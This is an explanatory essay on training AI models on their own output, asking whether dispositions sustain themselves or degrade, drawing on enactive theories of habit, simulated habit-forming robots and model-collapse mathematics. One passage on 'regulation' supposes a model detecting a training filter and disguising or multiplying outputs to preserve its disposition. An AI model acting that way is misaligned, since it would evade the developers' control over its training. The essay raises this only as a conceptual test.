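# Training AI models on their own output: do their dispositions sustain themselves or degrade?

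## What recursive training is, and what it would mean for a disposition to sustain itself

Recursive training means training an AI model, or its successor, on data that the model itself produced, usually over several rounds. Sometimes this happens unintentionally, when people post machine-written text online and developers later collect it with other data from the web. Often it is deliberate, as when a developer has a model write solutions to mathematics problems and trains on the good ones, or has a game-playing program learn from games against itself.

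A trained model has dispositions, which are stable tendencies to produce a certain kind of output in a certain kind of situation, such as answering a request for advice with a numbered list or opening a chess game with the queen's pawn. A disposition is measured by how often it appears. Under recursive training, a disposition shapes some of the next model's training data, and so affects how often it appears in later models. Machine-learning researchers have mostly worried that this loop degrades models. Enactive philosophers, who study minds as activities of living bodies, hold that a habit is a pattern of behaviour kept in place by its own exercise. Dispositions in a training loop might sustain themselves in the same way, or they might just grow more frequent and more uniform, or decay. Experiments can help decide between these possibilities, but only once the terms are defined precisely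 enough to test.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over enormous quantities of text. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. For each token, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. A sentence written by a model changes the weights exactly as the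 same sentence written by a person would.

Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen collection, such as examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces a whole answer, a person or program scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model is therefore already learning from its own output, and one can think of a single run as a recursive loop with very short rounds.

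A model's weights don't change between training runs, so it can answer a million questions with numbered lists and be no more disposed to use them afterwards. Earlier text in a conversation does influence later text, but that influence ends with the conversation. A model's outputs affect its lasting dispositions only if someone feeds them back into training. A person's nervous system, by contrast, changes automatically with use.

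### The loop and its variants

Each round of the loop, called a generation, begins when the current model produces a batch of outputs. A selector may discard some of them. The developer then trains either the same model or a new one on the remaining outputs, and the resulting model produces the next batch.

Much depends on what happens to the old data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the standard arrangements. Write X₀ for the original human data, X̂ₜ for the synthetic data from the previous model and Xₜ for the training set at round *t*. If new data replace old,

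Xₜ = X̂ₜ,

and if data accumulate,

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ∪ X̂ₜ.

Suppose the human collection holds 1,000 documents and each round contributes 1,000 synthetic ones. Under replacement, the training set contains no human documents from round one onward. Under accumulation, it still contains all 1,000 after nine rounds, out of 10,000 documents in total. The human share after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1), so it keeps falling but never reaches zero. Because the pool takes more compute to train on as it grows, some developers draw a sample of fixed size from it at each round. Others mix in a fixed proportion of data from outside the loop at every generation to limit drift.

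Schaeffer and colleagues object that many prominent predictions of failure assume replacement, whereas developers who pretrain on web data keep the data they already had. This objection seems right for pretraining, but less clearly so for reinforcement learning, where a developer commonly uses a batch of outputs once and then discards it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites work arguing that accumulation only delays the damage.

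Recursive training can also use other models' outputs. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) studies a population of models in which each retrains on a weighted mixture of its own outputs and the others'. A model that trains only on its own outputs is the special case where those outputs get all the weight.

Selectors vary even more. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs, and the rules of a game determine who won. A reward model, a second model that developers train to predict human ratings, can score answers to questions that have no checkable solution. A model can also select from its own outputs, for instance by keeping the answer that most of its attempts reach. Some developers compare outputs with reference texts and keep the closest; others generate *N* candidates and keep the best *n*, for a selection ratio of *n*/*N*. On the open web,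 the selectors are people and institutions. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people or institutions have to select machine-derived language before it persists in a community, and that whatever persists later becomes training data.

These selectors have different information, and some have very little. Qiao and colleagues consider hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records, and so must check synthetic data against their own partial collections. A hospital in that position will tend to throw out cases that are rare among its own patients but common elsewhere. Selection may also occur in experiments with no deliberate selection step, because most systems do not sample tokens at their raw probabilities. A low "temperature" setting makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a cut-off can exclude all but the top few. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026)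 reports that such settings prune rare events from the generated data.

### Habit as the enactive philosophers understand it

The prevailing view in psychology has long been that a habit is a link between a cue and a response. Repetition creates the link, and the cue then triggers the response. In this view, repetition explains how a habit forms. Enactive philosophers think it also explains why the habit persists.

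The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran defines a habit as a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination. "Sensorimotor" refers to the loop in which movement changes what one senses, which in turn changes how one moves. A habit forms when a way of engaging with the world and the mechanisms that produce it come to depend on each other for stability. This happens through plasticity, as each enactment strengthens the structures, such as synapses, that make the next one more likely. Barandiaran concludes that a habit is both cause and consequence of its own enactment. A footpath across a field is roughly similar, since walking keeps the grass short and the short grass draws more walkers. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulated robot to show that the idea can work.

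A path grows over if people stop walking on it. Enactive theorists call this precariousness. In *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) explain that the processes that make up a precarious system sustain a network and would eventually die out without it.

Barandiaran derives norms from precariousness. Because a habit can lapse, some circumstances are good for it and others bad. It needs surroundings regular enough for the pattern to recur, and it must be repeated often enough to last. It tolerates variation up to the point where the pattern breaks up. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, identify the norms of a habit with these conditions of persistence only. This is meant to explain why some things can fail and others cannot. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following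 in Autonomous Agency*, observe that a bacterium can fail to climb a sugar gradient, but that it makes little sense to accuse a planet of failing to follow its orbit.

One may doubt that having conditions of persistence is enough to give something norms. An ice cube has such conditions, and nobody thinks it has done badly when it melts. The enactive reply has to be that a habit helps to secure what it needs, whereas an ice cube does nothing to keep itself cold. The account therefore depends on self-maintenance, in which a process's own activity contributes to the conditions it needs to continue.

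Even then, the norm is the habit's own and may have little to do with anyone's good. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, uses nail-biting and smoking as counterexamples to a theory that explains action by its adaptive value. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese acknowledge a problem for their own side, because if self-maintenance is the only standard, every habit that keeps itself going is a good one. They answer that a habit should be judged within the whole bundle of a person's habits. A bad habit is one that flourishes by overriding others that the situation calls for, at a significant cost to the person's well-being. Likewise, a model's disposition could sustain itself very well and make the model worse, so evidence of self-maintenance is not evidence against degradation, or vice versa.

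### The flame and the bacterium

*Function, Anticipation, Representation*, by the theorist Mark Bickhard, distinguishes ways of persisting that talk of self-sustaining habits tends to blur. Some things persist if left alone. Bickhard's example in *Interactive Knowing* is an atom, which stays in an energy well until something knocks it out. Other things are processes that need constant exchange with their surroundings and disappear without it. Their upkeep may come entirely from outside, as when electric pumps feed a chemical bath. If a process contributes to its own upkeep, Bickhard calls it "self-maintenant".

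His standard example is a candle flame. It keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, melts the wax and vaporises it in the wick, and sets up a convection current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. But the flame can only burn, so it has no other way to keep going when the wax runs out. *Living systems* notes that people do not ordinarily say a flame consumes wax in order to preserve itself.

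A bacterium keeps swimming if it is heading towards more sugar, and tumbles if it is heading towards less, which gives it a new direction. Swimming helps to maintain the bacterium only under certain conditions, which Bickhard calls the "dynamic presuppositions" of the activity. When those conditions fail, the bacterium switches to an activity with different ones, so it needs some way to tell the two situations apart. Barandiaran and Rama have since used Bickhard's term in their own account of purposive behaviour, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*.

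Bickhard calls what the bacterium does *recursive* self-maintenance, but "recursive" has a different meaning in machine learning. He means that the system maintains its ability to maintain itself when circumstances change. In "recursive training", the word means only that the output of one round becomes input to the next, so a loop can run for a thousand rounds without anything in it maintaining itself as the bacterium does.

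Recursive training may not contain anything that sustains itself as a flame does. A model's stored weights are stable more in the way an atom is. If they are copied to a disk and left for ten years, the same dispositions will be there. A disposition is at risk, if at all, when somebody keeps retraining the line of models that has it. Because a developer usually runs the whole procedure, a disposition that lasts may be maintained from outside, like a pumped chemical bath.

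### Four questions to put to a disposition

These definitions lead to four questions, which are working tests made for this discussion, not an established method. A disposition may pass some and fail others.

The question of *exercise* is whether acting on the disposition helps to sustain it. The question follows from the claim that a habit both causes and results from acting on it. To answer it, one would run two training loops that differ only in whether outputs showing the disposition enter the training data. If the disposition persists equally well in both, something other than exercise is sustaining it.

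*Lapse* tests for precariousness by checking whether the disposition would fade if unused. Because stored weights do not decay, "unused" has to mean that training continues on data without examples of the disposition. This test is easy to pass on its own, since much of what a model has learned can fade when training moves on to other material. Fading is evidence of habit only where using the disposition would have prevented it.

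A disposition that sustains itself should also return after a disturbance. For example, a model that answers with numbered lists 60% of the time could be fine-tuned until it does so 30% of the time, then put back into the loop. If the figure climbs back towards 60%, the disposition has returned. If it stays near 30% or wanders, the loop is only copying whatever frequency it receives. A reward model that scores lists highly could also push the figure back up, as could an anchor of human answers in which lists are common. In those cases the stability comes from the reward model or the anchor, which could be shown by changing either one.

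The last question, drawn from Bickhard's bacterium, is about *regulation*, or whether the system changes its behavior in ways that protect the disposition when it is under threat. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese use the term "adaptivity" for a related capacity, an organism's ability to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its own viability. A model would show something like regulation if it detected that a filter was removing lists from the training data and responded by producing more of them or disguising them. An increase in lists would not be enough by itself, since a flame also grows when there is more to burn. Regulation is by far the most demanding of the four questions, and it also bears on the dispute over whether language models can be agents at all.

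### Amplification, narrowing and degradation

Even a large change in a disposition from one generation to the next may not show whether the disposition sustains itself. Three kinds of change are easy to confuse. Amplification is an increase in the share of outputs that show a given trait. Narrowing is a decrease in the range of outputs. Degradation is a decrease in quality by some stated measure.

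Suppose that a model attempts a set of word problems and gets 60 of every hundred attempts right: 40 by algebra, 15 by drawing a diagram and 5 by trial and error. The developer uses an answer key to discard the wrong attempts. If the developer trains on all the right ones, accuracy should rise, and the three methods should keep roughly their old proportions among the correct solutions. Now suppose that the developer instead keeps only the shortest correct solution to each problem, which is nearly always the algebraic one. A few generations later, the model gets 90 of every hundred attempts right, 88 by algebra, 2 by diagram and none by trial and error. Training has amplified the use of algebra and narrowed the range of correct methods from three to two. The average score has improved, but the model is probably worse than it was at problems that can be solved only with a diagram.

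Those numbers are invented, but Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for a much simpler "model", a bell curve fitted repeatedly to its own samples. If a selector keeps the samples nearest to some preferred target at each round, the average converges on the target and the variance goes to zero, so the outputs become nearly perfect by the selector's standard. This happens even when the old data accumulate.

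Degradation is the hardest of the three to define, because whether a model has degraded depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish a model's expected error over all real data from its expected error on rare cases. The first can hold steady while the second gets worse. "Model collapse", the usual term in this literature, broadly means the loss of rare outputs, and later of overall quality, when models train repeatedly on model output. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. Some require only that error rise, some require that it rise without limit, and others are about lost variety and do not mention error.

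The difference has already led to a dispute over a single graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on synthetic data and found that its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that both readings are correct under the definition each group was using. A doubled error score is degradation by any ordinary standard, but someone who hears only that the model "collapsed" will not know whether the error levelled off or kept growing.

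## A simulated robot whose habits keep themselves in place

The clearest worked example of a self-sustaining habit is a computer simulation. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* describes a simulated robot whose controller has no goal, no reward signal and no list of actions to choose from. When the robot's sensors and motors are close to a state they have been in before, the controller changes the motors roughly as they changed last time. Egbert and Barandiaran call this controller an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, "deformable" because the robot's movements alter it and "iterant" because those alterations make similar movements more likely. Since they published every rule, readers can trace exactly what keeps a pattern going, which nobody can yet do for a person's habits.

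### How the medium works

The robot's state is a list of numbers, one for each sensor and motor, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has two numbers, so its state is a point in a square and its behaviour traces a path through it.

As the robot moves, the medium stores records called nodes. Each node has a position (the state at that moment), a velocity (how fast and in which direction each number was changing) and a weight *w*, which starts at zero. The medium adds a node only where the existing ones are sparse or faint. A new node has no effect for its first ten time units. Without this delay, the newest nodes would dominate, and the robot would continue what it was just doing instead of repeating its past.

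Nodes affect the robot only when its state is close to them. If *r* is the distance between the current state and a node, the closeness *d* is

*d* = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 *r*²)).

This equals 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and almost 0 at 0.1. Each nearby node contributes the motor change it recorded, which pushes the robot to repeat its earlier movement. It also contributes a pull towards its own position, which brings the robot back towards familiar states when it strays. The medium averages these contributions, giving more weight to close and heavy nodes, and applies the result to the motors. It doesn't control the sensors directly, since their readings depend on where the movement takes the robot.

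The weight of a node changes according to

*dw*/*dt* = −1 + 10*d*.

Every node therefore loses one unit of weight per time unit, and gains up to ten while the robot's state is near it. The gain exceeds the loss only where *d* is above 0.1, within about 0.054 of the node. A node keeps its weight over the long run if *d* averages 0.1, as it would if the robot spent a tenth of its time exactly at the node and the rest far away.

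A second formula turns weight into influence:

influence = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 *w*)).

A new node has an influence of 1, and revisiting cannot raise it above 2. After 1,000 time units without a visit, its weight is −1,000 and its influence is about 0.15.

The averaging step divides by the total influence of the nearby nodes, so a faded node with no others nearby would still steer the robot much as it did when new. But if a fresh node lies equally close, it gets about 87% of the control. In the 2014 version, an unused habit therefore lapses mainly because newer movements displace it.

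### Trained habits and spontaneous ones

The first robot moved along a line with a light at its centre. For 20 time units, a separate training program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. When the medium took over, the robot kept oscillating at about the same speed, width and distance from the light. At time 35 the experimenters moved it back to its starting point, which put it in an unfamiliar state, and it quickly returned to the same oscillation.

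Some behaviours cannot be trained this way. If a robot oscillated widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten more, the medium could not reproduce the switch, because nothing in the sensors or motors marks when it happens.

A second robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors, so four numbers described its state. Simple training programs made it drive towards the light, weave towards the light, or steer away from it. Training lasted 100 time units. Every 50 time units, during training and afterwards, the experimenters moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random settings. In all three cases, the robot kept behaving as it had been trained to after training ended.

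These behaviours lasted longer than it would have taken unvisited nodes to lose most of their effect. Egbert and Barandiaran explain this by a loop between nodes and movement, in which the nodes steer the robot through the states that restore the nodes' weight. They infer this from the equations and do not report a comparison run without the restoring term. Such a run would have been a useful check, but the inference seems sound because the rules are simple and nothing else in the model can add weight to a node.

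In the third experiment, the experimenters did not train the robot. They filled the medium with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks, as a stand-in for the reflexes or parental help that might start a habit in an animal. They then ran a series of trials, each starting from a random position and lasting 100 time units, and sorted the robot's final movements by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. In all five, it stayed within a fixed range of distances from the light, although other random fillings produced robots that stayed away from it.

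This experiment gives stronger evidence that patterns form than that they need upkeep, because an unvisited node's influence falls only from 1 to about 0.88 over a single trial. Some patterns also brought about their own end. One robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement. For a habit to last, the repeated movement therefore has to lead back to where it began.

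### How the senses limit which habits form

The follow-up, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, changed the rules so that it is clear when a habit has lapsed. A node starts with a weight of 1,000 and loses 5 per time unit, so without a visit it reaches zero after 200 time units and then has no influence. Where no active nodes are near, the robot moves at random. Visits restore weight much faster than before, at up to 2,000 per time unit, so a habit can survive long interruptions. One pattern appeared at around time 250 and did not recur until about time 1,250. The robot then repeated it a few times, which restored the pattern's nodes enough for them to survive until close to the end of the run.

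Egbert and Barandiaran used this version to compare two robots that differed only in their sensors. One had directional light sensors, and the other had sound sensors that responded to how fast the robot was approaching or leaving a moving source. Both developed a habit of circling the source at a similar distance, but the patterns of sensing and movement that produced the circling were quite different.

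The detailed descriptions come from one run of each kind, which the experimenters picked from ten because it showed many habits and returned to some of them. Other runs soon settled into a single pattern. The experimenters also compared motor activity across 50 runs with each sense, and found that runs sharing a sense resembled each other more than runs with the other sense. Each sense made some movements easier to repeat, and no reward favoured one set of habits. The starting conditions matter too. In *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits*, Zarco and Egbert (2019) found that changing the settings of the medium produced robots with different habits.

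### Exercise, lapse, return and regulation

The robot's habits clearly meet the test of exercise, since a node gains weight only when the robot passes near it. They also lapse. In the 2014 version they are displaced, and in the later one they disappear. The closest counterpart to this decay in recursive training is the loss of outputs that a model happens not to produce in a given round.

The oscillating robot's recovery after the experimenters moved it is a case of return. The surroundings may have helped restore the behaviour, as a reward model or an anchor could in a training loop. But they alone cannot explain which behaviour came back, because the same body and light supported both approach and avoidance, depending on the robot's training.

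Regulation is much harder to establish. The pull towards familiar states corrects disturbances, but it operates in the same way whether or not the habit is in danger. Nothing in the 2014 controller responds to falling weights by acting to restore them. If anything, a node that loses weight becomes less able to bring the robot back. Egbert and Barandiaran leave the adaptivity of habits to future work.

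The later version has a better claim, because the robot switches to random movement when it runs out of familiar states, somewhat as Bickhard's bacterium tumbles when sugar becomes scarce. But the random movement is as likely to start a new habit as to restore the old one, so it keeps the robot forming habits without preserving any particular habit.

The controller in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (Woolford and Egbert, 2022) comes closer. It links five units, each of which stores past movements and controls the robot for a short stretch before handing over to another. The controller reinforces a movement if it leaves the robot in a position from which the next unit can also complete its usual handover, and inhibits the movements that led to a breakdown in the sequence.

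Woolford and Egbert tested it on a robot that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Across 64 runs, the share of circles the robot caught rose from 37% in the first 20 falls to 97% in the last 20, and the share of diamonds it avoided rose from 76% to 99%. The controller received no score for correct answers. However, they had fixed the links between units and arranged the falling objects so that keeping the sequence intact also solved the task.

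This controller changes its behaviour when an established pattern breaks down. But the network it protects was never at risk of disappearing, because its links stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The 2014 habits can disappear, but nothing comparable protects them. So neither robot fully combines the bacterium's precariousness with its ability to respond to a threat.

### Does it matter that someone designed the rules?

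Egbert and Barandiaran chose the rates of decay and reinforcement, and they built the medium so that movements would tend to repeat. A critic could therefore say that the robot's habits just carry out its designers' instructions. In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) state a strong form of this worry. They argue that a system can only follow its design if a designer has fully specified its identity and it cannot regenerate its own constitution. They do not conclude that artificial autonomy is impossible, because a designer can instead set up conditions under which a self-sustaining organisation forms.

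The medium fits that description at least in part. Its designers wrote the rule for how nodes gain and lose weight, but they did not specify the rounded square around the light. Animals don't choose the rules for how their synapses change either, so a designed rule alone cannot disqualify a system. The test is whether the particular pattern depends on its own activity, or whether the designer specified it and keeps it in place.

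Even a habit that passes this test may not belong to a subject. Barandiaran and Rama grant that a single habit has norms in a basic sense, but write that it "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". In their view, a subject requires a web of habits that depend on one another. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, holding that autonomy in the enactive sense requires a body that sustains and regulates itself. The simulated robot has no such body, and it would continue to exist if all its habits disappeared.

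### What a simulation can prove

The simulated robot shows that a behaviour can be both the cause and the result of its own repetition without a hidden goal or reward, which someone might have doubted before 2014. It cannot show that human habits work this way, because many other mechanisms could produce equally persistent behaviour.

The robot's controller was designed to make it repeat itself, so the repetition isn't much of a discovery either. The results that the designers did not build in are more informative, such as the loops that drift until they end and the different habits that come with sight and hearing.

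Di Paolo and Iizuka distinguish a model of a phenomenon from an instance of it. A model can be useful without being an instance; a simulated flame, for example, heats nothing. The robot is a less obvious case, because its nodes are numbers stored in a computer's memory, and whether they keep their weight actually depends on the simulated movement. The simulation may therefore contain a habit if a habit is only this kind of pattern of dependence, but it contains only a model of one if a habit also requires a living body.

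It is also unclear how far the mechanism scales. Each 2014 robot's state consisted of two or four numbers, and Egbert and Barandiaran expect that returning to an earlier state will become harder as states include more numbers. Woolford and Egbert report a related criticism from Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, who consider such models too minimal to explain intelligent behaviour and want artificial agents that can develop increasingly complex networks of habits.

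## What the mathematics of repeated retraining shows

The simplest version of a training loop can be solved exactly. Suppose that a model writes *n* answers per generation and that a share *p* of them are numbered lists. The developer trains the next model only on those *n* answers, and the new model uses lists exactly as often as they appeared in its training data. This simplified loop leaves out nearly everything about neural networks, but one can add an anchor and a selector to it separately to see how each affects the tendency to use lists.

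### Copying alone

If a model uses lists 60% of the time, a batch of 100 answers might contain 57 with lists, or 64. The next model, trained on that batch, uses lists at the rate found in it. These random changes cancel out on average across many runs, so the expected share stays at 60%. In any single run, however, the share drifts, and if it reaches zero, it stays there because the next model has no lists to learn from.

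If a disposition appears in a fraction *p* of a model's answers, and the next model is trained on a random sample of *n* answers, the chance that the disposition vanishes in that generation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 answers, this chance is about 37% for a disposition that appears in 1% of answers and practically zero for one that appears in 60%. Rare dispositions therefore tend to vanish first, even though nothing in the retraining selects against them.

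Variety also shrinks. One can measure it as the probability *H* that two randomly chosen outputs are of different kinds. Two outputs of the new model trace back to the same training answer with probability 1/*n*, in which case they match. Otherwise they differ as often as outputs did before. The expected variety after *t* generations is therefore

*H*ₜ = *H*₀ (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ,

which for *n* = 100 comes to about 37% of the original after 100 generations.

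This process has the same equations as the Wright-Fisher model of neutral drift in population genetics, as Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, and Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, both show. In that model, every gene copy in a new generation duplicates a randomly chosen copy from the last, and no variant has an advantage. Riis also covers the case where only part of the text is regenerated each round, which slows drift but leaves a word's expected share unchanged. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models as "fixation", the geneticists' term for one variant taking over a whole population. A closed loop of this kind eventually produces only one kind of output, and according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, each kind's chance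 of being the one that remains equals its starting share.

This kind of retraining would not restore a disposition after a disturbance. If a developer pushes the model that writes lists 60% of the time down to 30%, its expected rate from then on is 30%, and the chance that it eventually writes only lists also falls from 60% to 30%.

Larger samples do not help with this. Riis considers n-gram models, simple language models that predict each word from the few words before it, trained on an unlimited quantity of text. This eliminates random sampling error, but there is still a continuous range of distributions that retraining reproduces unchanged. If a disturbance moves the text from one of these distributions to another, it stays there.

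Under copying, every disposition passes the tests of exercise and lapse equally, because any disposition disappears at once if the developer removes every example of it from the training data. When a model writes a list, it gives the next model an example to copy, but this does not make the disposition to write lists more robust.

### Adding outside data

Now suppose 10% of each generation's training data are human answers, and a share *q* of those answers are lists. The expected share of lists in the next generation is 0.9*p* + 0.1*q*, so the gap between *p* and *q* shrinks by a tenth each generation and halves in about 6.6 generations. If humans use lists 60% of the time and a disturbance has pushed the model down to 30%, it will be at about 45% after six or seven generations and 56% after twenty.

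The model returns to the rate of lists in the human answers. If the developer switches to human answers of which 20% use lists, the model will move toward 20%, however long its predecessors favoured lists.

The share never settles exactly, because sampling keeps disturbing it. Gilestro derives how much variety survives in the long run when each generation trains on *n* generated and *m* real samples. As a fraction of the variety in the real data, it is

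*m*(2*n* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²).

When *m* is much smaller than *n*, this is roughly 2*m*/(2*m* + 1), which does not depend on the number of generated samples. One real sample per generation preserves about two thirds of the variety, and ten preserve about 95%. With 90 generated answers and 10 human ones, the formula implies that the share of lists would fluctuate around 60% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

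Gilestro's conclusion that the number of real samples matters, and not their share, holds for long-run variety, but the share still determines how quickly a disposition recovers from a deviation. Ten human answers in a training set of 10,000 would also preserve about 95% of the variety, but a deviation would take nearly 700 generations to halve.

Rare dispositions need far more outside data. If something occurs once in 10,000 real samples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it. Choosing the data with the disposition in mind helps. In one of Gilestro's simulations, real data concentrated on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7%.

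### Adding a fixed selector

Suppose instead that there is no outside data, but a reward model favours lists by 1.5 to 1. Each generation multiplies the odds of a list (lists divided by non-lists) by 1.5. If lists start at 1% of outputs, their odds are 1 to 99. After ten generations the odds have grown by a factor of about 58, so lists make up 37% of outputs, and after twenty they make up 97%.

These figures don't account for random variation in sampling. If the developer trains on only 100 selected answers, the disposition still has about a 22% chance of vanishing in the first generation. If that happens, the selector will have no lists to favour.

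The selector also brings the share back above 97% after nine generations if the developer cuts it from 97% to 50%. But the selector keeps pushing the share towards 100% rather than holding it at 97%, and a reward model that scored lists lower would push it towards zero just as steadily.

Combining the two can be misleading. With the same reward model, when human answers make up 10% of the training data and 20% of those answers are lists, the model's share of lists settles at about 77% and returns to that level after a disturbance. Even a model that has rarely used lists, and starts at 5%, ends up there, so the level comes from the reward model and the data mix. An observer might still think the model itself maintains it, because 77% is neither the human figure nor the extreme that the reward model favours.

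That comparison shows why exercise does not cause the return. The simulated robot's history determined which behaviour came back, whereas in the toy model the anchor and the selector determine where the model ends up, and its history affects only how long it takes to get there. This depends on the selector being fixed. If a model instead keeps whichever answer most of its own attempts reach, its starting point can affect where it ends up.

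### Discarding old data or keeping it

The published theorems mostly concern continuous quantities, such as the average and spread of a bell curve (a Gaussian). *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) analyses a loop that fits a bell curve to *n* samples, replaces them with *n* new ones drawn from the fitted curve, and fits again. It proves that the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically to zero, more slowly for larger *n*.

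The variance usually shrinks even though each round's estimate of it is correct on average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose mean is 1, but a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves only 75% of the original, so the product of many such factors usually shrinks. In a few runs the variance grows very large, which keeps the average up while the variance in nearly all the others falls.

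The narrowing is slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that it takes roughly 4*n* generations, or 400 when *n* is 100. In the same analysis, a word that occurs λ times in the original data survives *k* generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*). A word that occurs 500 times therefore has a better than 99% chance of surviving 100 generations, but for a word that occurs once, the guaranteed chance is only about 1%.

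Xu and colleagues also describe replacement as a random walk of the model's parameters, in which more samples make each step smaller, according to a summary in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025). With a fixed sample size, the error grows without limit, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also reports. To contain the error, the number of samples per generation has to grow faster than the number of generations.

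Keeping the old data changes this. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each generation produces *T* synthetic examples, with random noise of variance σ² added to the model's predictions. The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

*E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

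If each new batch replaces the last, the noise from every generation adds up in full, and the error after *n* generations is *nE*. If the batches accumulate, the *i*-th makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/*i* as much, and contributes 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The total is

*E* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*.

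Training later models on more data does not fully explain why accumulation helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a loop that discards all the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, matching the size of the accumulated pool. Its error still grows slowly but without limit, roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept |
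|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error, in linear regression.*

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression. The proof for regression assumes that the true relationship is linear and that every generation reuses the same inputs. Even then, the error never falls below its starting value, and accumulation limits how far the model can drift without removing existing drift.

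Retraining on the pooled data can, however, largely undo a change to the model if the stored data are left alone. Suppose the pool holds ten batches in which 60% of responses use lists, and a developer alters the model so that it writes one batch with 30%. A new model trained on all eleven batches will use lists about 57% of the time, and the expected share in later models will stay there. Some of the ten batches came from earlier models in the line, so those models' use of lists contributes to this return.

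The pool is therefore somewhat like the robot's nodes, in that records of past behaviour steer later behaviour. But the stored batches do not fade with disuse as the nodes did, and new batches only dilute them. The pool also depends on the developer to store the batches and train on them again.

### How much real data is enough

Developers who collect text from the web get some new human writing each time, but often cannot tell it from machine writing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyse this case for Gaussian data in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In their setup, all earlier data is kept, a fraction α of each new batch comes from the current model, and the fitting procedure treats all samples alike.

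Each batch's real fraction is multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool when it arrives. The fitted curve converges on the true one exactly when these products add up to infinity over all generations. Any fixed real fraction is enough, even 1%. With batches of equal size, the real fraction can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A fraction that falls as 1/ln *t* still works, but one that falls as 1/√*t* does not.

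The paper's title could be misleading, because only the *share* of real data vanishes. The number of real samples grows without limit in both examples, and in the second even that is not enough. If no real data arrive after the first batch, the average squared error of the fitted mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

Convergence can also be so slow that a loop certain to recover eventually still gets worse for as long as anyone runs it. While less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, though from a higher level. Above half, it falls much more slowly. To halve the squared error, the pool must grow 32-fold when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and by a factor of about 10¹⁵ when 99% is. In simulations, the error at first rose by 25% in the 90% case and by 62% in the 99% case.

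*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a broader result for accumulating data and maximum-likelihood training, which picks the model that gives the training data the highest probability. Under standard assumptions, such training avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the number of samples grows slightly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs cases where the method would recover the true distribution given enough real data, but collapses arbitrarily quickly once synthetic data are added. These cases are artificial, but they show that a method's success on real data doesn't guarantee that it will avoid collapse when models are repeatedly trained on their own output.

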